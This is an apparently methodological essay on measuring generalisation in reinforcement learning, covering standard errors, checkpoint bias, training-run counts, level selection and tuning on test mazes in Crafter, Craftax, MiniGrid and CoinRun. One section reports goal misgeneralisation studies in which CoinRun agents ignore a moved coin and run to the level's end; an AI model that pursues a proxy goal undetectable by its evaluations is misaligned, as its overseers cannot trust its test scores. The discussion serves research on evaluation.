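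But the agent keeps learning, so a precise average over twenty versions of it can still be a poor estimate of what the latest one can do. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) also takes an agent's final return from a smoothed curve. When it scores only the last checkpoint, the returns of its DQN agents vary more between training runs. The extra variation may be partly measurement noise and partly real instability that the smoothing hid.

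Smoothing also helps much less if every evaluation reuses the same eight levels, as can happen in Crafter. For an unchanging agent, the variance would then be s_level²/8 + s_play²/160. In the example, that is 9/8 + 16/160, or about 1.2, so the standard error is 1.1 instead of 0.4. Averaging twenty evaluations would remove most of the randomness from play but none from the choice of levels, so a smooth curve could still be too high or too low throughout.

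The error bars on the transfer curves are standard errors across eight evaluation episodes. Error bars for a 95% confidence interval would be about 2.4 times as long, and they still would not account for differences between training runs.

### Reporting the best checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent from some point in training. Experimenters often save many, evaluate each one and report the highest score. This inflates the result, because the checkpoint with the highest score tends to be both good and lucky in its evaluation episodes.

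Suppose an agent has stopped improving and has a true mean return of 47. An experimenter evaluates it 100 times, each time on eight fresh worlds, and reports the highest score. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard error of 2.1, the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true mean, or about 52. With a standard error of 0.19, as in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, it would be about 47.5. The bias is smaller if the agent improves a lot during training, because then only the last few checkpoints have a realistic chance of scoring highest.

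Choosing the checkpoint on one set of levels and scoring it on another removes the bias, as does deciding in advance which checkpoint to report. Zhu and colleagues used the checkpoint from the end of training, and *Tape* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on unfamiliar rules, averages the last three evaluations whether or not they are the best. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends that studies of generated games and repairs distinguish a typical attempt from the best of many, and the same distinction applies to checkpoints.

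Ferrao and Cunha published whole curves, so this bias does not affect their main results. However, they did use noisy scores to choose the weight of C-BET's reward for agents learning from scratch. They trained one agent with each candidate weight and kept the one with the best final return. A lucky run could have determined the choice, but that luck would not carry over to new training runs with the chosen weight.

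### A different draw of levels

Procgen selects test levels at random, so testing the same agents again uses different levels unless the experimenter fixes the selection. Keshari measured the effect on the twelve Heist agents trained for 25 million steps, six with each of two network designs, by comparing the designs' mean returns on three separate draws of held-out levels. Each agent played 128 episodes per draw. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the designs were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. At the usual threshold of 0.05, two experimenters testing the same agents could have reached different conclusions about whether the designs differed.

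This is unsurprising because the returns are so noisy. These agents completed about 30% of held-out levels and earned 10 points for each, so single returns have a standard deviation of about 4.6, and an agent's mean over 128 episodes has a standard error of about 0.4. The two designs differed by only about 0.7 points. The difference between their generalisation gaps was more stable, with a p-value of at most 0.019 on every draw.

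Keshari responded by fixing the draws in advance, averaging each agent's three scores and counting each agent once in any comparison. Treating the three scores as three agents would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Pooling the draws cannot remove the error that comes from the choice of levels, because all 384 episodes come from the same 100 held-out levels. Each agent plays each level about four times on average, and replaying the levels more often would not reduce that error.

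### How many episodes to run

If s is the standard deviation of a single return and m the margin wanted, the number of levels needed for a 95% interval, with one play each, is roughly

n = (1.96 × s/m)².

For a success rate near 50%, s is 50 percentage points. The Craftax rows below use two values of s. The first, 6.1, is the lower limit from Zhu and colleagues' figures, and the second, 9.7, is the rough estimate that includes all the randomness in play.

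| Measure | Margin | Levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate near 50% | ±20 percentage points | 25 |
| Success rate near 50% | ±10 percentage points | 97 |
| Success rate near 50% | ±5 percentage points | 385 |
| Mean return in Craftax | ±2 | 36 to 91 |
| Mean return in Craftax | ±1 | 143 to 362 |
| Mean return in Craftax | ±0.5 | 572 to 1,446 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many levels. The formula uses the normal approximation, so very skewed returns may need more.

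A comparison between two agents needs fewer levels if both play the same ones. A level that is hard for both lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. The tester should then calculate the standard error from the level-by-level differences. Some luck remains, because a particular set of levels can still suit one agent better than the other. For example, the p-value still changed in Keshari's comparison, although the two designs played the same draws.

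Testers can also run more episodes where results vary most. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot-controlling agents based on GPT-6, found that a task's score on a single layout was "spiky". In its evaluation set, the 23 most variable of the 42 tasks run on four layouts each and the other 19 run on one, for 111 episodes. The overall score varied less than when every task ran three times, which took 126 episodes. A tester of RandomMazes could give more episodes to the maze sizes with the least predictable results, as long as each size kept its original weight in the final average.

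The Crafter study could have measured its final agents much more precisely without running more test episodes. Its schedule comes to about 800 test episodes per agent over the task phase, with eight in each evaluation. Evaluating half as often would have freed about 400 episodes for testing the final agent, each on a new level. The standard error of the agent's score would then have been about a seventh of the standard error from eight levels.

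## Why one training run is not enough

Ferrao and Cunha trained each of their transfer agents once. Testing one of those agents on enough new levels could show that it plays well on them, but not that its method is better than another, because a second training run of either method would produce a different agent. Ferrao and Cunha's conclusions are mostly about methods, such as whether C-BET suits DreamerV3 and whether DreamerV3 outperforms IMPALA. A single good run shows that a method can produce a good agent, but not how often it will.

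### What the error bars leave out

Suppose an experimenter trains R agents with the same method and plays each of them K times on the same L levels. The last section split an agent's return into its overall mean, the effect of the level and play randomness. With several agents, the overall mean also varies from one training run to the next, with a standard deviation of s_run. The effect of the level now has two parts. Some levels are harder for every agent, and each agent also finds particular levels easier or harder than the other agents do. If s_shared and s_own are the standard deviations of these two parts, then

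variance of the mean = s_run²/R + s_shared²/L + s_own²/(RL) + s_play²/(RLK).

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, applies this formula to agents on small grid maps. The formula comes from generalizability theory, long used to analyse test scores and ratings. The last section's s_level combines the two level effects, so s_level² = s_shared² + s_own².

More levels and more plays reduce every term except the first, which only more training runs can reduce. With one run, s_run² stays at its full size, and the experimenter can't estimate it because the usual estimate divides by R − 1, which is zero. If a lucky training run added 2 points to an agent's return on every level, the results would look exactly like those of a method that is 2 points better.

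For example, Zhu and colleagues trained two Craftax agents with the same code and settings, though one run stopped near the end and resumed from a saved copy. The agents had mean returns of 45.33 and 47.50 over 10,240 test episodes each. The standard error from the choice of worlds was at most about 0.24 for each agent, so the difference of 2.17 is more than six times its standard error. An experimenter who thought the agents came from different methods would have reported a near-certain improvement.

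The error bars in the Crafter study's graphs are easy to misread. For agents that learned from scratch, they show variation across five training runs, but for the transfer agents they show only variation across one agent's eight test episodes. A reader could use the spread of the five scratch runs as a rough estimate of how much transfer runs would vary, although pre-training might make runs differ more or less.

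*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of language models trained with reinforcement learning, avoids the problem by treating each retraining run as one observation, however many prompts and answers it includes. *Let's Play Again* (2019) raised the opposite concern about Atari agents. Researchers often trained several agents to account for chance in training, but they did not necessarily take equal care to account for how much each trained agent's scores varied.

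### A reversal between two versions of the study

Ferrao first reported these experiments in a 2024 bachelor's thesis, which Cunha supervised. Some results for agents that learned MiniGrid from scratch changed direction in the 2025 paper.

| MiniGrid, learning from scratch | 2024 thesis | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of C-BET on DreamerV3 | Higher return | Lower and more variable return |
| DreamerV3 and IMPALA | DreamerV3 ahead throughout | IMPALA ahead |
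| Training runs | Not stated | 5 |
| Training length | 1 million steps | 3 million steps |
| DreamerV3's planning ratio | 32 | 64 |

The planning ratio sets how much DreamerV3 trains on imagined play for each step in the real environment. In Crafter, where the training length and planning ratio stayed the same, C-BET helped DreamerV3 slightly and DreamerV3 beat IMPALA in both versions.

The five runs may have shown that the thesis results were luck, but the other changes could also explain the reversal. In the thesis, C-BET's advantage in MiniGrid was largest early on and shrank as training continued, so it could have become a disadvantage after the first million steps. The higher planning ratio could also matter, because C-BET's advantage seemed to shrink as the ratio rose when Ferrao and Cunha varied it in Crafter. They drew no firm conclusion, because they trained only one agent per setting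 and many of those runs hit a time limit. The weight of C-BET's reward can't explain the reversal, since it was the same in both versions.

Comparing the five newer runs with the thesis results at 1 million steps would remove the difference in training length. The planning ratios would still differ, and matching them would require new runs at the old setting.

Ferrao and Cunha had limited computing power, so they ran the transfer experiments only once per algorithm and environment. In MiniGrid, the DreamerV3 transfer agent earned almost no reward for the first 200,000 steps and then overtook IMPALA. They attributed the slow start to C-BET, but it could also have been bad luck, because chance strongly affects how soon an agent first finds a rare reward.

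The Craftax runs show how large that influence can be. Zhu and colleagues measured how often three agents trained with the same method defeated a gnome warrior in episodes where they reached the mines. About halfway through training, two agents did so about 1% of the time and the third 68.5%. By the end, all three were between 75% and 79%. An experimenter with only one of these runs could have concluded at the halfway point that the method teaches this skill well or that it hardly teaches it, depending on the run.

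### How much identical runs differ

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the TRPO algorithm ten times with the same settings on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were so far apart that they seemed to come from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016.

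Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one split shows that this can happen but not how often. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer measured how often in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018). They took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested whether the groups differed. Because every run used the same algorithm, any difference they found was a false alarm. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test gave a false alarm about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal spreads, gave one only slightly more than 5% of the time.

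A small number of runs can also hide a real difference. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of the DDPG algorithm on HalfCheetah. With five runs each, the mean returns were 3,523 and 4,905, but Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that with five runs each, the test would miss a true difference that large 51% of the time. With ten runs each, the p-value was 0.0037.

The number of runs needed per method is roughly

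R = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s_run/d)²,

where d is the true difference that the experimenter wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, works through a case where success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

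The calculation requires an estimate of s_run, and estimates from only a few pilot runs tend to be too low. In an example from Colas and colleagues, an experimenter who needs 17 runs could conclude from a misleading pilot of 5 runs that 7 are enough. They recommend doing at least 20 pilot runs, and then using more runs than the formula gives.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) could follow such advice in *CRAX* because their simulator was fast. They trained eight algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks, 20 times each, and calculated how the 95% confidence interval narrowed as they added runs. The table gives that interval's half-width as a percentage of the mean score. For comparison, the middle column gives the half-width of a standard t interval as a multiple of s_run.

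| Training runs | t interval, in multiples of s_run | Robot tasks, as a percentage of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | About 90% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.7 | About 5% on the easiest tasks, 30% on the hardest |
| 20 | 0.5 | Still about 30% on the hardest |

With three runs, the intervals overlapped for most of training and did not show which algorithm was better. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree, so an experimenter who stopped there would have had no warning that results could vary more. Results on the hardest tasks stayed uncertain even after 20 runs because training occasionally failed altogether.

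Tomilin and colleagues used ten runs for most of their comparisons because the intervals narrowed only slowly beyond five. That is a reasonable compromise for their tasks, but the right number also depends on the measure. Reveron-Fonseca trained a network with memory and one without it 30 times each, and the success rate on the test maps was 25 percentage points higher with memory. About ten runs of each network would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success. It would take about a hundred if the experimenter recorded only whether each run had "acquired" the task by passing a threshold. Chance in the test episodes caused 76% of the variation in that result, since a run near the threshold can pass or fail by chance.

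More runs could not have shown what caused the 25-point lead. Reveron-Fonseca found that a network of the same size without memory came within 3.3 points of the one with memory when it also received the number of elapsed steps as input, so most of the apparent benefit of memory came from tracking elapsed time. Similarly, repeating the fixed-seed test would not replace the controls described earlier.

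### Summarising a handful of runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, looked for ways to draw more reliable conclusions from a few runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, where most published results came from three or five runs. The usual summary, the median score across games, needed 50 to 100 runs to become reasonably precise.

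They recommended the *interquartile mean* instead. It pools the scores from all games and runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. They calculated its confidence intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each game. The interquartile mean needed far fewer runs than the median, but with only three runs its intervals were still too narrow.

The interquartile mean is less suitable for a fixed-seed test in a single environment. If six of eight transfer agents have a return of 6 and two never learn anything and have a return of 0, the ordinary mean is 4.5 but the interquartile mean is 6. The interquartile mean hides the two failures, which may be the most important result. With so few runs, the experimenter can list every return.

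Experts disagree about which interval to calculate. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend the bootstrap for most comparisons because it does not assume that returns are normally distributed. They add that it usually needs more data to give a tight interval, and they advise experimenters to check the distribution of their runs to see whether a t interval would be valid. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs and prefer Welch's test.

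There is a strong case against using the bootstrap for very small samples. The three main agents that Zhu and colleagues trained had mean returns of 46.05, 46.94 and 47.10. A simple bootstrap draws three values from these, with repeats allowed. One of the 27 equally likely draws picks the lowest value three times, a probability of 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. The same is true of the highest value, so the interval runs from the lowest return to the highest. If returns are equally likely to fall above or below the true mean, all three fall on the same side a quarter of the time, so this "95%" interval misses the true mean 25% of the time. The t interval, 45.3 to 48.1, is more realistic.

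### More runs or more levels

The Craftax figures can also help divide a testing budget. The three main agents' mean returns had a standard deviation of 0.57, and at most about a tenth of that variance came from measurement error. The last section found a spread of about 6.1 between worlds for a single agent, after averaging ten plays of each world. If each run is tested on its own random draw of L worlds, the variance of the method's mean is

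(0.57² + 6.1²/L) / R.

The two terms in the brackets are equal when L is about 114. With fewer worlds, most of the error comes from the choice of worlds, and testing on more of them reduces it with little extra compute. Above that number, differences between training runs cause most of the error, and only more runs will help much.

However, three runs give a very poor estimate of s_run. If run means are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.57 is 0.30 to 3.6, which puts the break-even point between 3 and about 425 worlds. When Zhu and colleagues trained three more agents with the same method on different hardware, the standard deviation was 1.23, which would put the break-even point at about 25 worlds. Their other groups of three, trained with other methods, had standard deviations from 1.0 to 2.8. The table shows the standard error of the method's mean return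 if s_run is 0.57 and if it is 1.23.

| Training runs | Worlds per run | Standard error if s_run is 0.57 | Standard error if s_run is 1.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 114 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 114 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An experimenter with one run and eight worlds should add worlds first, because going from 8 to 114 greatly reduces the error and requires no further training. Going from 114 to 1,024 reduces it much less, especially if s_run is 1.23.

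Cost matters as well. For a fixed total budget, the most efficient number of levels per run is

L = (spread between levels / s_run) × √(cost of a training run / cost of testing one level).

Each Craftax run took about 2 billion training steps, and a test episode lasted about 1,463 steps on average. The spread of returns with one play per world was about 9.7, as estimated in the last section. If a test step takes as much compute as a training step, the formula gives a best number of about 20,000 worlds per run, which would add only 1.5% to the total steps. A transfer run in Crafter lasts only 2 million steps. If a test episode there lasted 500 steps and the spreads had the same ratio as in Craftax, the best number would be about 1,100 levels, so eight is far too few in either environment.

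### Comparing two methods on the same levels

Testing both methods on the same levels cancels out the shared difficulty of those levels. Suppose this shared difficulty accounts for three quarters (an invented figure) of the variance between Craftax worlds. If each method is trained once and s_run is 0.57 for both, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is as follows.

| Worlds | Different worlds for each agent | Same worlds for both agents |
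|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 114 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,024 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Using the same worlds helps most when there are few of them. But neither shared worlds nor unlimited episodes can reduce the figure below 0.81, which is √2 × 0.57, because the difference between two agents includes the luck of both training runs. Two equally good methods, trained once each, would differ by more than 1.6 points about 5% of the time. If s_run is 1.23, that threshold rises to 3.4 points. With one run per method, the experimenter cannot tell which threshold applies.

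A few runs can be enough when the difference is large. Zhu and colleagues ran each method three times, and their curriculum led by 4.8 points (95% interval 2.7 to 6.9). About halfway through training, the lead was 2.1 points and the interval included zero. By the formula above, detecting a true difference of 1 point would take about 6 runs per method if s_run is 0.57 and about 24 if it is 1.23.

Experimenters can also pair the training runs, for example by pre-training both methods on the same fixed level and comparing the results within each pair. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) tested this idea in an economic simulation. Pairing reduced the error when the results in the two arms tended to rise and fall together, and had no effect when they were unrelated. A shared pre-training level could well produce such a correlation, since an unusually barren map would limit what both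 methods could learn, but initializing two different networks from the same random seed probably would not.

### Repeating the pre-training as well

An experimenter who wants to save time might pre-train one agent and fine-tune five copies of it. The five results would all share the luck of that one pre-training run. If pre-training contributes a variance of s_pre² and fine-tuning s_fine², the variance of the mean over R copies is

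s_pre² + s_fine²/R,

whereas repeating both phases gives (s_pre² + s_fine²)/R. Suppose both standard deviations are 1. Five copies of one pre-trained agent then give a standard error of 1.1, compared with 0.6 for five complete runs. The experimenter would also underestimate the error. The five copies differ only through fine-tuning, so the usual calculation would give about 0.45.

The pre-training level also needs to vary between runs. If all five agents explore the same Crafter map, the results apply only to pre-training on that map, which may have been unusually rich or poor. A general claim about pre-training on a single level requires testing several levels, with each agent still confined to one. Giving every run its own level is the most efficient way to estimate the average, because 20 runs then sample 20 levels, whereas five runs on each of four levels sample only four.

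The second design can still show where the variation comes from. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) used a similar design for agents that operate websites, combining three separate draws of training data with eight training seeds. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. More came from the choice of data and from differences that neither factor explained. In the fixed-seed test, the pre-training level is the agent's data, so it could matter more than the random initial weights. The same design could show whether the level or chance in training caused the wide differences among Moulin and colleagues' single-level MiniGrid agents.

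### What more runs would cost

Researchers repeat training only a few times mainly because each run takes a lot of computing time. Agarwal and colleagues note that three to ten runs were typical, and that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of computing on one graphics processor.

In the Crafter study, 1 million steps with DreamerV3 took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. A transfer run has two phases of that length, so it would take at least four days, and probably more because the task phase uses two copies of DreamerV3. Five runs would take about 20 days. Five more runs of an agent trained from scratch for 2 million steps, and five of an agent pre-trained on varied levels, would bring the total to about 60 days. IMPALA took six hours per million steps, so the same 15 runs would take about a week with it.

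Faster simulators have made repeat runs much faster for some algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues could train PPO for 500 million steps on one of their robot tasks in 13 minutes. Craftax-Classic, the fast rewrite of Crafter, could similarly speed up training for model-free agents in the fixed-seed test. It would help DreamerV3 much less. That agent took 48 hours per million steps, or about six steps per second, so most of the time probably went into training its networks rather than running the game. Ferrao and Cunha used a version with 200 million parameters. A smaller one would allow more runs in the same computing time, but the results would apply to the smaller agent.

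## What success on new seeds does not show

Suppose an experimenter avoids all the problems described so far. Twenty agents each explore a different Crafter map, are scored precisely on thousands of held-out levels, and clearly beat every control. Ferrao and Cunha wanted to know whether knowledge carries over to "novel configurations", and this result would be strong evidence that it does. But the new maps differ from the old ones only in ways the generator allows, and we can't tell from a high mean return what the agent is pursuing or where it fails.

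### Changes that the generator never makes

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated *interpolation*, where the test environments are similar to the training ones, from *extrapolation*, where they differ. They used six control tasks and varied physical properties instead of maps. In Hopper, for example, a one-legged robot has to walk 20 metres. Its torso density is 1,000 in the standard version, drawn from 750 to 1,250 in the "random" version, and drawn from either 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 in the "extreme" version. Motor power and joint friction vary in the same way. The table gives success rates for agents trained with PPO.

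| | Trained and tested on the standard version | Interpolation: trained and tested on the random version | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six tasks | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Hopper | 86% | 40% | 10% |

The extrapolation figure combines three cases: standard to random, standard to extreme, and random to extreme. Under this scheme, an agent trained on thousands of Crafter maps only interpolates when it plays new ones, while an agent trained on a single map has to extrapolate. Neither agent faces anything like the extreme version, because no level seed takes the generator outside its usual range.

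Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, tested agents outside that range in Crafter. They gave common objects such as trees, cows and zombies three new appearances each without changing the rules. They trained each kind of agent ten times for 1 million steps and reported the Crafter score, which combines the success rates for the 22 achievements and gives rare ones extra weight.

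In ordinary Crafter, where every episode has a new map, a simple PPO agent scored 10.4 in training and 10.3 in the test, so new maps caused almost no drop. When the objects had only their new appearances, the same kind of agent scored 7.3. The table shows test scores by how often the new appearances had occurred in training. The object-centric agent divides the image into patches and learns which ones to attend to.

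| Share of each new appearance in training | Simple agent | Agent with memory | Object-centric agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.3 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 7.3 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| 4% | 9.1 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| 16% | 10.0 | 11.4 | 10.6 |

Stanić and colleagues also changed the number of objects, but those results are harder to interpret because the change also makes the game easier or harder. One easy version had about four times as many trees, cows and pieces of coal as usual, and a fifth as many zombies. When agents trained on that version moved to ordinary Crafter, the simple agent's score fell from 13.1 to 8.8 and the object-centric agent's from 18.6 to 12.8. Simple agents trained on ordinary Crafter scored about 10.3 on it, so training on the easy version lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Object-centric agents trained on ordinary Crafter scored only about 11.3, less than those trained on the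 easy version, so the drop from 18.6 to 12.8 came from the harder game and not from a failure to generalise.

Newer benchmarks try to change one thing at a time. For *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a platform game whose appearance they can alter without affecting the task. They compared 34 pairs of training and test settings using a standard PPO agent. New backgrounds and lighting often made the success rate collapse, while changes to the character's appearance did much less harm. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes four separate changes to a grid world: the agent starts on a different side, the obstacles begin to move, the rewards change, or the agent's view shifts by one cell. Of these, a level seed would normally vary only the starting position. Other benchmarks vary the rules, as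 *Tape* does, or the task. *CrafText Benchmark* (2025) adds written instructions to Craftax and supports testing on a held-out set.

### Random levels or controlled changes

Kirk and colleagues object to relying on level seeds alone because a seed has no meaning beyond the level it produces. If an agent solves 70% of random mazes, the score doesn't show whether it fails on long routes, on dead ends or when the goal is out of sight. An experimenter can measure these features afterwards and sort the results by them. In Crafter, the array of every cell's contents would make this fairly easy. But features often occur together. Larger mazes have longer routes and also hide the goal more often, so the experimenter can't separate the two causes by sorting mazes by size and has to control each feature directly.

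Researchers who control the environment's parameters can also test new combinations of values. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 then combines values the agent has seen separately but never together. With random levels, it is difficult to confirm that a combination never came up in training.

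Random levels still have advantages as tests. They are easy to produce, since a generator like CoinRun's gives what Cobbe and colleagues call an "arbitrarily large and easily quantifiable supply". They also cover a broad range of situations, so they can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. An experimenter can draw a new set for every test, which makes it hard to tune an agent to particular levels. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) criticises the usual alternative, a small set of hand-designed levels, as arbitrary and unrepresentative of general performance.

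However, random levels also depend on arbitrary choices. Jiang (2023) points out in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that randomising a simulator for training requires assumptions about how likely each kind of level should be, and that in a large space the useful levels may hardly ever come up. The same is true of testing. If a dangerous situation occurs in one level in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random levels has less than a 10% chance of including it.

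Kirk and colleagues think that testing on held-out level seeds should be standard throughout reinforcement learning, even though it tests generalisation only weakly when training uses the full range of levels. For new environments, they favour having the experimenter set the important features and a generator fill in the rest. MiniHack, which is based on NetHack, already works this way. The same approach seems right for Crafter, with random maps used to estimate the mean return and controlled changes used to find out what it depends on.

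### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the far left and the coin is always on the far right. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. The agents learned to avoid the obstacles and reach the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin in a random accessible place, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

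Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent remains competent in the new environment but behaves as if it had a different goal. They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position within the last 20% of the level, and agents trained this way could find coins anywhere.

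Held-out levels from the original generator could not have exposed the problem. In every level that the generator can produce, an agent that always heads right and one that heads for the coin end up at the same place and earn the same reward. Both agents therefore have the same V(π, c) on every level *c* and the same J(π), so testing them on all 2³² level seeds would not tell them apart.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the intended one. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only a share α of the training levels distinguish the goals, a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal on every level has a mean return at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within α of the best possible return may therefore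 stop at such a policy. A small test can easily miss the problem too, because it may include none of the levels that distinguish the goals.

This result shows only that an agent can finish training with the wrong goal. Moving 2% of the coins greatly improved Langosco and colleagues' agents, although ignoring the coin would have reduced their return by at most 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that prioritise levels with high *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible return. These methods reduced goal misgeneralisation compared with training on random levels, but did not always prevent it. They also require levels in which the goals differ, which the original CoinRun generator does not produce.

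The wrong goal can also be collecting something rather than reaching a place. Langosco and colleagues built another game in which the agent uses keys to open chests and earns a reward only for opening them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half were useless. A Crafter agent could similarly learn to gather more wood than it needs, and this might never lower its score on new maps with the usual proportions of resources.

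One objection to the CoinRun result is that an agent can pick up a moved coin by accident, or miss one it was trying to reach. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple rule that ignored the coin and kept moving right with random jumps. The difference is too large to be due to chance in the test episodes, but Armstrong and colleagues think it could come from the trained agent avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In some levels, their agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever while the coin was visible behind it.

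Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin as a similar baseline. Their agents missed the real coin less often than in this baseline, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

The agents' behaviour also fit both "go right" and "go to the end wall", so it was unclear which goal they had learned. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agents reached the wall, they ran through it and kept going right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so even a single agent did not have one consistent goal.

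A more basic objection is that the agents may have had a set of reflexes rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition depends on whether goal-seeking explains an agent's movements better than a fixed rule for reacting to what it sees. They calculated this only for artificial paths on a small grid, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The training rewards also didn't determine which goal was right, since both goals earned the same amount. These objections limit what the experiment shows about the agents' internal workings. But the agents ran past the coin whether they had a goal or only reflexes, and no score on the original levels could have predicted that.

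### Levels that the agent never solves

A mean return can also be high because an agent does very well on most levels and always fails on the rest. Here are invented success rates for two agents on ten levels:

| | Levels 1 to 8 | Levels 9 and 10 | Mean | Worst 20% of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

Agent A can fail on any level, but it can succeed on that level if it tries again. Agent B will never solve levels 9 and 10. Playing each level once cannot distinguish them, because both would succeed in about 80% of episodes.

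Rutherford and colleagues score an agent on its worst levels. They generate 10,000 random solvable levels and have the agent play each one ten times. They then select the fraction of levels with the lowest success rates, have the agent play those again, and report the mean success rate from this second round. This is a version of *conditional value at risk*, the average outcome in the worst cases.

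The second round is necessary because some levels have low scores only by chance. Agent A has a true success rate of 80% on every level. If it plays 10,000 levels ten times each, the worst 20% will have an average success rate of about 62% in the first round. When it plays those levels again, their average will rise to about 80%, while Agent B's worst levels will stay at 0%.

Rutherford and colleagues used this method to compare ways of choosing training levels, and found a difference that mean success rates would not have shown. One way, *Sampling for Learnability*, picks levels that the agent solves only some of the time. In a robot navigation task, all the methods had similar success rates over the full range of levels, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst ones. In MiniGrid, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed test levels, but Sampling for Learnability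 again did better on the worst random levels.

Averaging over training runs can also hide failures. *PACE* (2026) reports results from ten training runs per method for a MiniGrid maze called 16Rooms. One method solved the maze 52% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points between runs. Some of its agents must have solved the maze nearly always and others hardly ever, so the average describes few of them well.

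The method is harder to apply to Crafter, where episodes have no single goal. A low return may mean that the map has little food or no accessible diamonds, so the worst levels could be the poorest maps unless the experimenter checks for this. An experimenter could instead compare each return with the best that any available agent has achieved on the same map. Even then, the worst levels would come from the usual generator, so they would share any feature it never varies. In the original CoinRun, for example, even the worst 1% of levels have the coin at the end.

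### Tuning on the test levels

Researchers usually try many settings before they report a result. Choosing the setting that scores best on the test levels inflates the result, just as reporting the best checkpoint does.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) reports zero-shot transfer to hand-designed MiniGrid mazes, but its researchers had chosen their settings by the average return on three of those mazes (SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze). The agents never trained on these three, but the choice of settings favoured agents that did well on them. The other test mazes give cleaner evidence, though two were variants of the original three.

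*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) used the same three mazes to assess agents during development, and 16Rooms is still one of the twelve test levels in *PACE*. *PACE* also includes a method from the 2021 paper in its comparison. Over the years, researchers' choices can thus fit a whole family of methods to a few public mazes, even if no single researcher tunes much.

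Researchers can generate new levels for the final score, but this protects only against tuning to particular levels. If they spend months improving a method on CoinRun, the method may come to suit CoinRun's jumps and obstacles, and testing on new CoinRun levels will not reveal that.

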